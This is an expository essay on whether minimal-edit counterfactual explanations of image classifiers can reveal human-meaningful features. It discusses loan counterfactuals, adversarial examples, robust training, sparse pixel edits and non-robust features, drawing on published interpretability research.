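# Whether minimal-edit counterfactual explanations can name human-meaningful features of images

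## Counterfactual explanations of image classifiers and their appeal

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as species of bird or stages of a disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned in training. Nobody can read the reasons for a particular decision off those numbers. A counterfactual explanation instead shows how the image would have to differ for the classifier to give another specified answer. The minimal-edit approach looks for the smallest such difference, on the reasoning that a small change leaves out whatever did not matter. Birdwatchers and eye doctors already have words for the differences that matter to them, such as the plumage on a bird's head or a lesion in the retina, but how closely the computed edits match those words is an open question.

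### What a classifier takes in and gives out

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each consisting of three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier receives only this list and returns a score for each class, often a probability or its logarithm. The class with the highest score is its prediction.

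Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each of the numbers that encode it. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their scores tie for the highest, and the classifier's answer switches from one class to the other across it. A minimal edit is the shortest move that takes the image across the boundary, by some stated measure of length.

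A network computes intermediate grids of numbers, called feature maps, between the pixels and the scores. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) divides a network that distinguishes 200 species of bird into two stages. A feature extractor turns the photograph into a feature map, and a decision network turns the feature map into scores. The feature map measures 7 by 7 by 512, so it has 49 cells, each corresponding roughly to one region of the photograph and holding 512 numbers. The numbers in a cell over the bird's head depend on what is in that part of the picture, but they are unlabeled, so somebody would have to examine how they behave to find one that stands for "beak".

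### The refused loan and the closest possible world

Before counterfactual explanations were applied to images, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people turned down by an automated system. The proposal came during a debate over whether the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives such people a right to an explanation. In their example, a lender refuses a loan because the applicant earns £30,000 a year, but would have granted it if she had earned £45,000.

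A counterfactual explanation has the form "The system returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on. If those variables had instead had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with every other variable unchanged, it would have returned p′." Many statements of this form are true of any one decision. For Wachter and colleagues, the ideal one changes the values as little as possible.

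Their phrase for the result of such a change, the "closest possible world", goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. *Counterfactuals* (Arregui, 2025) recounts that Lewis opened his 1973 book on the subject with the claim that kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails. On his analysis, the claim is about worlds where kangaroos have no tails but that otherwise resemble ours as much as the lack of tails permits. A world where tailless kangaroos have also grown a third leg doesn't count against the claim, because it differs from ours more than it has to. Likewise, in the closest world where the applicant gets her loan, her income is higher but her age and debts are unchanged.

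Wachter and colleagues borrowed the notion of closeness without a theory of how to measure it, a question they note philosophers have debated for decades without agreeing. They also used no causal model. A jump in income usually comes with a new job, but the basic form of their explanation raises the income and holds the job fixed. They do allow several variables to change together to keep the imagined case realistic.

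Their account connects counterfactuals to explanation through belief. If someone would not believe p if q were false, then q explains why she believes p. In one of their examples, a person trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. The star sign correctly explains the trust, even though it has nothing to do with honesty, because the explanation describes the believer and not the world. Similarly, if a classifier recognises a bird species by the water behind the bird, a correct counterfactual explanation will involve water, whether or not an ornithologist would identify the species that way.

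### Why the form appeals

Around the same time Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He complained that computer scientists mostly relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is, and he drew four findings from the survey:

- Everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another.
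- They are selective. People pick one or two causes out of a very large number.
- They are social, in that the explainer fits them to what the listener already believes.
- They cite causes. Statistical generalisations leave people unsatisfied unless a cause stands behind them.

The loan statement fits this list well. It contrasts refusal with approval, singles out income from everything on the application form, and uses a term the applicant understands. Browne and Swift (2020) noticed this fit in *Semantics and explanation* and treated the two proposals as complementary.

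Contrast does more than suit people's habits, since it also makes the job smaller. Miller uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, calling the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Suppose a program has labelled a picture of an arthropod as a beetle. To explain why it chose beetle and not spider, it is enough to point out that the animal has six legs, where a spider has eight. Eyes and wings need not come up. To explain why it chose beetle, full stop, one would have to cite every cause. The foil also determines which answers are any good. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door if the alternative was leaving it shut, and fails if the alternative was turning on the air conditioning. In a counterfactual explanation of a classifier the foil is the target class, which the user can simply choose. (The foil is an alternative output. The word "counterfactual"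 refers to the altered input that would produce it, and the two are easy to mix up.)

Not everyone accepts that all explanation is contrastive. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that some why-questions come from curiosity about how a fact came about and have no hidden foil. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who thinks that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts without special apparatus. Neither objection seriously undermines the case for counterfactual explanations, which requires only that people often ask contrastive questions and can use the answers. Miller's survey supports that claim well.

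A second attraction is that nobody has to look inside the model. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their score on the law school entrance exam (the LSAT) and their race. Even this network has 941 adjustable weights, and a list of them would help no one. The counterfactuals are short. For example, one student had an LSAT score of 39, and the network would have predicted an average grade if the score had been 34. For the black students in the sample, the search raised the exam score and also changed the race to white, which showed that the network relied on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual includes only some of the things the decision depends on.

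The Court of Justice of the European Union has considered explanations of this kind. Its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a variation in his data would have led to a different result. It also held that merely handing over the algorithm would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

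Finally, a counterfactual suggests what to change. People reason this way about their own mistakes. After a near-accident, for example, a pilot may think that he would not have begun the landing if he had understood the controller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) reports psychologists' finding that people who think this way persist longer and do better at related tasks than people who dwell on how things could have been worse. The smallest change is not always the most useful, because it may involve something the person cannot alter, so Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals.

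With images, it is less obvious who should make the change, since an auklet cannot alter its beak to be classified differently. The person who can act is usually a developer, who learns that the classifier depends on the background and retrains it, or a student, who learns where to look. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues list among their method's limitations that explanations should probably relate to actions the user can take, and they call parts of images "a blunt tool for explanation".

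### From income to pixels

A counterfactual explanation of an image is usually another image. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) uses the standard toy example, turning a handwritten 3 into an 8 so that a digit classifier reads it as an 8. *FiRe* (2026), a paper on producing such images, also requires in its definition that the new image preserve whatever is irrelevant to the decision.

In an example from Goyal and colleagues, a classifier labels a photograph as a Crested Auklet, and the user asks why it is not a Red Faced Cormorant. The older kind of explanation, a map of the regions that contributed most to the answer, might highlight the crown, the slender neck and the coloured beak. The two birds share many of these features, so the map does little to answer the question. The counterfactual explanation, made by copying regions from a real cormorant photograph, marks the beak area in each picture.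 If the auklet's beak area looked like the cormorant's, the classifier would give cormorant a higher score.

This reads much like the loan statement, but the word "beak" came from a person looking at the marked pictures. In the loan case, "income" was already on the application form, and the search only had to find a new figure for it. The variables in a photograph are 150,528 colour intensities. A report that the red value of some pixel would have had to be 143 instead of 97 might be true, but it would be uninformative. Browne and Swift make this point with the redness of a single pixel in a picture of a building, and add that the mathematics is the same whether the numbers represent incomes or pixels.

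This difficulty is hard to see in Miller's beetle example because his imaginary program sorts arthropods by features such as the number of legs. It can use "six legs" just as the lender can use income. A network that has learned only from photographs may contain nothing that corresponds to a count of legs.

A small change is also harder to define for images. Raising an income changes one variable. Giving a bird a different beak changes thousands of pixels, though a birdwatcher would call it a single change, and a faint tint over the whole photograph may change the pixel values less overall than any new beak would. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) describe a face that lies right on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", so that almost any slight disturbance will change how it is classified. They argue that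 it is better to alter the mouth decisively and leave the rest alone than to make faint changes to unrelated pixels that have the same effect. That seems right, but it requires some way of telling the computer what a mouth is. Wachter and colleagues wrote that counterfactuals would need further research before anyone could rely on them for natural images.

### Four achievements

The loan statement accomplishes several things at once, which makes them easy to run together. For an edited photograph they come apart:

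- The edit changes the classifier's answer to the target class.
- It locates the difference, by showing where in the image the two classes diverge.
- Somebody, or some further program, puts the difference into words that people in the domain use.
- There is evidence that the classifier responds to the property those words name, and not to something else that changed along with it.

The last of these is the most demanding. Suppose an edit replaces the auklet's beak area, the classifier's answer changes to cormorant, and an observer attributes the change to beak colour. The edit also altered the beak's shape and some of the background around it, and the result would look the same if the classifier responded only to shape. Testing the observer's explanation would require changing the colour alone, preferably on many birds. This was easy in the loan search because income was a separate variable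 that could be changed while everything else stayed fixed.

A classifier may also respond to a property that nobody expected. Bender and colleagues show a hair-colour classifier that changes its answer from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair is made darker, and also when the person is given a beard. Both edits are easy to describe. An explanation that showed only the darker hair would look sensible but hide a fault in the classifier. They therefore rank a poor-quality image that correctly reveals the features in use above a good-looking one that does not, and they criticise existing methods for concentrating on image quality and keeping changes small. According to *Looking in the mirror*, the field is still working out what makes a counterfactual explanation good.

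One of Goyal and colleagues' bird examples shows that an edit can change a classifier's answer without identifying a feature that distinguishes the two species. The single most effective replacement in that photograph puts the other bird's long legs where the query bird's head was. The method keeps adding replacements until the classifier gives the target class, so the answer does eventually change. But a head and a pair of legs are not counterparts, so marking them does not locate a difference between the species or give a birdwatcher a field mark to look for. Goyal and colleagues can only guess at what the classifier responded to, and suggest that the edit perhaps turned the bird's shape around. If so, the classifier was reacting to the way the bird happened to be standing.

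## What the smallest change in pixels looks like

### The search and its measure of distance

Write x for the query image, x′ for an edited version of it, and f for the classifier. Browne and Swift state the search for a minimal edit as an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here y′ is the target class and d is some measure of the distance between the two images. A strict condition like f(x′) = y′ is awkward to search under, so Wachter and colleagues turn it into a penalty. They let f(x′) stand for a numerical score and y′ for the score they want, and look for the x′ that minimises

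λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the score is off target and the second when the image has moved far. The number λ sets how much one counts against the other. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem, raise λ and solve it again until the score is close enough to the target. (Later papers often attach λ to the distance instead, so that a larger λ means a smaller edit.)

Three measures of distance are common:

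- L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- L2 squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root. This is ordinary straight-line distance.
- L0 counts how many inputs changed, however large the changes are.

Changing one input by 10 units and changing 100 inputs by 1 unit each both give an L2 distance of 10, but their L1 distances are 10 and 100. Minimising L2 therefore tends to spread a change over many inputs, while minimising L1 tends to concentrate it on a few.

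The choice of distance measure matters even with three variables. When Wachter and colleagues used plain squared distance on their law student data, the search gave one student a race of 0.3, although the data recorded race only as 0 or 1. After they restricted race to those two values, the search raised another student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and her exam score by only about two points. Grades have a much narrower range than exam scores, and plain squared distance does not adjust for this. Wachter and colleagues recommend L1 distance, with each change divided by the variable's typical spread in the data. Pixel values all share one scale, so this problem does not arise with photographs, but a worse one does.

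### A worked example

The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. In this example, a score below zero means auklet and a score above zero means cormorant. The photograph again has 150,528 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the photograph scores −2, so an edit has to raise the score by 2.

The smallest L2 edit moves every input in the direction of its weight, by 2·w/‖w‖², where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. That sum is 150,528 × 0.0001, or about 15.05, so each input moves by 2 × 0.01 / 15.05, or about 0.0013. An ordinary digital photograph stores 256 levels of each colour, spaced 1/255 or about 0.0039 apart, so the edit moves each input by about a third of one level, which nobody could see. Saving the picture would round the edit away, but moving 51,000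 of the inputs by one whole level each has the same effect on the score, survives saving and is still invisible.

The effect on the score depends on the direction of the changes. Moving every input by one level in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 5.9, while moving each one up or down at random typically shifts it by about 0.015.

Now suppose the edit must change as few inputs as possible. Each input can contribute at most 0.01, so at least 200 must change, and more if they start at middling values and can't move through their full range. The 200 could fit into 67 of the 50,176 pixels, and a viewer might well notice them as specks. But all the weights are the same size, so any 200 inputs with suitable starting values will do, and they need not be neighbours or form a beak. Minimizing L1 length doesn't help either, because both edits have an L1 length of 200. With unequal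 weights, an L1 search would use the inputs with the largest weights first, wherever they were in the picture.

This arithmetic follows Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which points out that the effect on the score grows with the number of inputs even if the largest change to any single input stays fixed. They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The most damaging edit that changed no pixel by more than a quarter of its range raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but a person looking at the pattern of changes would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

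Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks, though not linear, are nearly so near any one image. There the gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each input, acts like the weights in a linear model. The researchers used the signs of the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each input, and changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, by shifting each input by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

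The suspicion was only partly right. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that networks behave less linearly along the route to an adversarial image than along a random direction. As in the worked example, though, many tiny coordinated changes can add up, and the distance measure includes nothing about the parts of a bird. The exact mechanism is still disputed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks pack more features into a layer than it has units, so the features overlap. An edit can then activate many unrelated features slightly, and their overlaps add up on the one that matters. This would explain why the edits look like noise, though the paper's most direct evidence comes from toy models.

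### The same recipe as adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) worked on this optimisation problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, four years before Wachter and colleagues proposed it as a source of explanations. Szegedy's team looked for the smallest L2 change that would make a network assign a chosen label, with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1. They also used a penalty in place of the strict condition on the label. They called the results adversarial examples, and found them for every network and every image they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label a range of photographs as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or less than two colour levels.

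Random noise is far less effective than adversarial changes at making a network misclassify images. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) takes the L0 version to its limit by changing only one pixel. The attack starts with 400 candidate edits, each a pixel position and a new colour, then repeatedly combines candidates and keeps those that work better. It changed AlexNet's answer for 16% of the photographs tested from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures 32 pixels across, it succeeded on between 23% and 35% of images, depending on the network. The success rate exceeded half only on a version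 of CIFAR-10 that contained blurred, rotated and otherwise altered pictures.

These results go beyond the worked example, where one pixel could move the score by at most 0.03. They also show that sparsity alone doesn't make an edit meaningful. A one-pixel edit is as sparse as possible, and a viewer can locate it exactly, but a dot of odd colour is not a property of a bird or a dog.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of method give the same result. They approximate the classifier's score near the input by a linear one with weights w. Let m be the gap between the current score and the target score, and let λ be the weight on distance. Wachter's method then changes the input by

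m · w / (‖w‖² + λ)

DeepFool, a standard adversarial attack, repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and steps to the estimated decision boundary. Its step follows the same formula, with λ set to zero and the boundary as the target. The two edits point in the same direction and differ only in length, and this difference shrinks to zero as λ does. With m = 2 and the weights above, the formula again gives 0.0013 per input. A second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, moves the input by c · w for a constant c, so it matches when c = m/‖w‖². The theorems limit how far apart the results can be, with tighter limits for inputs that start near the boundary.

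They also show that keeping the edits realistic doesn't separate counterfactual methods from adversarial ones. One counterfactual method and one adversarial method both search inside a generative model, and the two methods have the same objective if they use the same model and may change every variable.

Pawelczyk and colleagues checked their results on tables of personal data, including income and bail records, and ranked the variables by how much each method changed them. On the income and bail data, the rankings from Wachter's method and the two attacks had average correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. They ran no experiments on images, and a linear approximation is least reliable in the directions that adversarial edits take. The better evidence for photographs is that the optimisation problem is the same and that solving it on an ordinary network reliably gives invisible edits.

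Those edits are faithful to an ordinary classifier in the sense that they change its answer, but they show no feature that a person could name. Wachter and colleagues attribute this to unsuitable distance measures and to edited images that fall slightly outside the space of real ones, while Browne and Swift attribute it to the lack of meaning in pixels themselves.

### Why robust classifiers give visible edits

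Another possibility is to change the classifier. In adversarial training, the program looks for the most damaging small change to each training image and then adjusts the network to classify the changed image correctly. Repeating this throughout training produces a robust classifier.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains the effect with a simple model. One input matches the correct answer 95% of the time, and many others each lean very slightly towards it. A classifier that averages all the weak inputs is right more than 99% of the time. But an adversary can reverse the average by shifting every weak input by twice its lean, which is a tiny amount. The paper proves that, in this setting, any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary data is at most 19% accurate under attack. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier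 that relies on the one strong input and is 95% accurate.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, observed something similar in small networks trained to compress and reconstruct 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features in every setting, while ordinarily trained networks sometimes kept them all. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so the experiment illustrates the idea more than it tests whether the idea holds for images like photographs.

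If a classifier ignores the weak inputs, an edit has to alter something more strongly tied to the class. This matters more than the guaranteed resistance to edits, which is modest. One widely used robust network was trained to withstand edits of L2 length 3, or only about two colour levels per input when spread evenly over a photograph of the size in the worked example. An edit of length 12 comes to about eight levels per input if it covers the whole picture, but 79 if it is confined to one hundredth of the inputs, which would be plainly visible.

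An edit can be visible without resembling anything recognizable. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) distinguish between realistic changes, which lead from one realistic image towards another, and unrealistic changes, which lead away from realistic images. They prove that, when the changes are very small and random, a model is insensitive to unrealistic ones exactly to the extent that its gradient points along realistic ones. Their experiments indicate that robust training produces this insensitivity. They also argue that an ideal classifier's gradient highlights only what distinguishes the classes, such as the animal and not the scenery. This assumes that the scenery is unrelated to the class, which is often untrue in real image collections.

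Networks can also be designed to be robust. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes networks whose output can never change more than their input does. With a suitable training objective, their gradients point towards the nearest real example of another class.

### Sparse edits in image space

*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) edits the pixels of ImageNet photographs directly, using a robust classifier and no generative model. It builds on *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020), in which the classifier tended to become highly confident in the target class only after L2 edits had made features of that class appear.

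Boreiko and colleagues turn the usual problem round. They fix a budget ε for the size of the edit and look for the image within that budget to which the classifier gives the highest probability of the target class:

maximise log p(target class | x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

All pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The result is the most convincing edit of a given size, which is not necessarily the smallest edit that changes the answer. They recommend letting the viewer vary the allowed size and watch the picture change.

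The distance ‖x′ − x‖ₚ raises the size of each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root, so p = 1 gives L1 and p = 2 gives L2. "Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space" reports that L2 edits affected the whole picture, including background unrelated to the object, while L1 edits gave isolated pixels extreme, unnatural colours. The paper uses p = 1.5 instead.

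Their formula for a single step shows why this is a compromise. Apart from the limits on pixel values, each input changes in proportion to the size of its gradient raised to the power 1/(p − 1). For L2 that power is 1, so an input with ten times the gradient of another changes ten times as much. For p = 1.5 the power is 2, so the same input changes a hundred times as much. As p approaches 1, nearly all the change goes to the inputs with the largest gradients. Lowering p would not help in the worked example, where every gradient is the same size. The sparse edits are coherent only because the robust network's large gradients already cluster on the object.

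Standard attack programs take a step and then project the image back into the permitted region, but no efficient projection is available for p = 1.5. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. At each step it approximates the log-probability by a linear function, finds the permitted image that maximises this function, and moves part of the way towards it. Any point between two permitted images is also permitted, so the algorithm needs no projection. Their version adjusts the step size during the run, and they run it for 75 steps from each of five random starts.

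Eighteen machine learning researchers judged edits of 94 images. For each version they could tick any of three descriptions that they thought applied:

| Description | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Introduces meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle yet understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The L1.5 edits were clearly subtler than the L2 edits and somewhat more realistic, but no better at introducing meaningful features. The judges did not have to name the features, so the study is evidence that people recognised something of the target class, but not that they could name it.

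The strongest results concern features that should not affect the label. Edits aimed at the class "Granny Smith" repeatedly produced shapes like lettering. Boreiko and colleagues found watermarks on 90 of the 1,300 training images for that class, 53 of them from the agency iStockphoto. They added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to test images. Among the images that the robust classifier labelled Granny Smith, the share that showed one fell from 61.1% to 43.8%. In one case, the watermark alone changed an image's label from bell pepper to Granny Smith.

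This example includes all four achievements. The edit changed the answer and showed where the lettering appeared. People got the word "watermark" from inspecting the training images. The evidence for that word came from a separate experiment, outside the search for a minimal edit, that varied the watermark and measured the effect.

The evidence from edits towards "white shark" is weaker. Editing a picture of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" produced a shark, but editing it towards "white shark" produced a grid. Many training photographs of white sharks include the bars of a diver's cage, so "cage" is a very plausible name for the grid. Boreiko and colleagues support this name with the training images, but do not report adding cages to other pictures, the way they added watermarks.

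### The cost of explaining a robust classifier

The robust network in these experiments classifies 57.5% of test images correctly, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary network with the same architecture and 86.6% for a stronger ordinary one. People who want an accurate classifier will generally use an ordinary network, which the edits do not explain. When Boreiko and colleagues applied their method to an ordinary network, its confidence in the target class became high without any meaningful change to the picture.

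Findings from a robust classifier can carry over to an ordinary one. The watermark reduced the precision of the Granny Smith label from 90.3% to 53.2% in the ordinary network of the same design, and from 90.3% to 68.3% in the stronger one. But each network had to be tested to establish this. According to Tsipras and colleagues, ordinary and robust classifiers can rely on quite different features, which is a reason to expect that some findings won't carry over. An edit made with a robust classifier is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the ordinary one, and it may miss the features that give the ordinary one its extra accuracy.

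More robustness doesn't always give better edits either. Boreiko and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 to resist L2 changes of different sizes. Training against changes of length 0.1 was too weak to give realistic edits, lengths from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar results, and artefacts increased again at 1.0.

### Lighting and other properties of the whole picture

Even with a suitable classifier, requiring sparse edits rules out some properties that people can easily name. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) gives lighting as an example. People can say that a picture is brighter in a few words, but brightening it changes nearly every pixel.

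Suppose one edit brightens the whole photograph in the worked example by a tenth of the full range. Another repaints a beak that covers one hundredth of the image, changing each input there by half the range. The brightening changes 150,528 inputs and has an L1 length of about 15,050, while the repainting changes about 1,500 inputs and has an L1 length of about 750. The repainting is the far smaller edit by either measure, even if the classifier responds mainly to brightness.

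The budgets that Boreiko and colleagues used for ImageNet are similarly restrictive. If a photograph of this size is brightened evenly, their L2 budget of 12 allows an increase of at most about eight colour levels, their L1.5 budget of 50 allows four or five, and their L1 budget of 400 allows less than one. So the measures that best confine an edit to the object also leave the least room for a change in lighting. A larger budget would permit the brightening, but also a great deal of repainting. Goldwasser and Hooker instead make their changes in the compressed representation of a generative model, where a change in lighting need not count as thousands of separate changes.

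## Whether an explanation needs inputs that already have meaning

The same kind of search gave a useful sentence about a loan and an invisible change to a photograph. Browne and Swift call this contrast the explanatory divide. They argue in five steps that it comes down to meaning:

1. Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples solve the same optimisation problem.
2. Counterfactual explanations explain a decision, and adversarial examples do not.
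3. The choice of distance measure doesn't account for this.
4. Nor does the claim that adversarial images fall outside the set of "possible worlds".
5. The difference must therefore lie in whether the quantities that the search changes mean something to people.

Browne and Swift treat meaning as the relation between a sign and what it stands for. A quantity inside a network means "whiskers" to the extent that it reliably correlates with whiskers, and the match can be rough, as it is for many ordinary words.

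Taken literally, the argument rules out explaining a photograph's classification by editing its pixels, because a single pixel value means nothing to anyone.

### Whether the two are the same thing

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, accepts that one optimisation problem can produce both, but denies that they are the same thing under two names. He defines them as follows:

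- A counterfactual is the closest input to x that receives a different answer from the classifier.
- An adversarial is any input within a chosen distance ε of x that receives a different answer, provided that this answer is wrong.

To show that the true label matters, he imagines a classifier of handwritten digits that correctly labels every image that has a true label. The search still works on this classifier and might turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9. But it can never find an adversarial example, because the classifier makes no mistakes.

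The other distinction, which Freiesleben treats as less important, is how close the altered input must be to the original. Suppose a higher salary alone would get a woman her loan. The lender's program would also approve an application that raised her salary and changed her gender to male, but anyone reading that as an explanation would wrongly conclude that gender mattered. A counterfactual therefore has to be as close as possible to the original. An attacker can tolerate unnecessary changes, and may even prefer a larger edit because it is more likely to fool other classifiers too.

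Both distinctions are sound, but neither accounts for why some changes explain a decision and others don't. In another of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. This is an adversarial example, but it is also a very clear explanation of a bad lending program, so step 2 is too strong. The example also supports Browne and Swift, because the explanation is clear thanks to everyone knowing what a pet is. The distance condition doesn't help with photographs either, since the closest alternative for an ordinary image classifier is usually the invisible edit, which is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example.

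Freiesleben argues that this overlap arises because training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. The nearest image that the classifier labels differently is probably in a region with no training examples, where its answers are unreliable.

His perfect classifier raises a problem for step 5 as well. It labels as a 3 every image that people clearly see as a 3, so an edit can change the label only if people no longer clearly see a 3. Yet its inputs are ordinary pixels. If a classifier's boundaries match people's, its minimal edits will be visible even though no single input has meaning.

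### Distance and possible worlds

Steps 3 and 4 reply to Wachter and colleagues, who blamed unsuitable distance measures and unrealistic images. On distance, Browne and Swift agree that an explanation should change few things, but they cite the one-pixel attack as evidence that changing few things isn't enough. They overstate how often the attack succeeds, though a few successes would be enough to support their point.

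Some other measure might work, but Freiesleben gives a more general reason to doubt it. Adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so a measure that matched human judgement would also have to count them as close, and the search would still find them. He leaves the question to experiments, but his argument seems to be the better one for step 3.

Browne and Swift argue that adversarial images could exist in a possible world. They cite experiments in which the images still fooled classifiers after researchers had printed them and photographed the prints with poor cameras, and they add that people already live among manipulated images. Freiesleben notes that a bad print or a changed camera angle can undo the effect, but it survives often enough to show that the images are possible. Wachter and colleagues could still make the weaker claim that such images are very unlike the ones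 in the training set. But even a perfectly realistic edited image would explain nothing if nobody could see how it differed from the original.

### Recognisable edits of raw pixels

The experiments by Boreiko and colleagues test step 5 more directly. Their edits were often recognisable with a robust classifier, but not with an ordinary one. Both classifiers took pixels as input and the method was the same, so the difference must come from what each classifier had learned to respond to.

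Browne and Swift could answer that the meaning came from the training instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a simple model that supports this answer. In it, the inputs average μ in one class and −μ in the other, and both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier weights the inputs by Σ⁻¹μ.

Suppose a classifier has two independent inputs. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.001. The second input is faint, but a classifier using it alone would identify the class 99.9% of the time, compared with 84% for the first. The classifier that uses both gives them weights of 1 and 100. The smallest L2 edit that brings an average member of the first class to the decision boundary changes the first input by 0.001 and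 the second by 0.11, so a viewer would notice almost nothing.

Robust training in this model leaves the averages alone but makes the classifier treat every input as more variable than it is. It replaces each variance s with

s/2 + a + √(as + s²/4)

where a is larger when training guards against larger edits. If a is 0.1, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.11, and the weights 0.84 and 0.90. The smallest edit now moves the inputs by 0.51 and 0.55. It is nearly seven times as long as before, and much of it falls on the input that people can see.

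Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as imposing a prior, an assumption about which features the classifier should use. Researchers chose this assumption, training the classifier to resist small changes because a human viewer would ignore them. A generative model also depends on human choices, since it learns from photographs that people took and selected.

So Browne and Swift are wrong if they mean that each input needs its own meaning. Their claim still holds in a weaker form, in which something has to align the classifier, or the search, with what people can see. Even then, people may recognise an edit but be unable to name what it changed.

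### Patterns that predict the class but have no name

So far it has been possible to dismiss an invisible edit as exploiting a malfunction. Ilyas and colleagues show that this is often a mistake. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

which means that it correlates with the correct answer. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

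E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

The relevant features are useful but not robust. They predict the class, but a small edit can remove or reverse the prediction.

To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each training picture, they chose a new class at random, made a small adversarial edit so that an ordinary classifier gave that class, and relabelled the picture to match. For example, a dog with an invisible edit towards "cat" was labelled a cat. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unedited pictures with their correct labels.

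In a second version, a fixed rule determined the new class, so all the dog pictures, for instance, were given the same new label. A classifier that learned from the visible content of these pictures would misclassify ordinary ones.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Edited pictures, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
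| Edited pictures, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give 10% accuracy. The new classifiers did far better, although the invisible edits were all they could usefully learn from. Whatever pushes a picture towards "cat" must therefore also be present in real pictures of cats.

Minimal-edit explanations have difficulty when a classifier relies on a pattern that helps it correctly identify cats but that nobody has a word for. An edit that uses such a pattern is faithful to the classifier, but people can't name what changed. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a classifier relies on such features, its explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people. They also warn that methods which force explanations to look sensible hide some of what the classifier uses.

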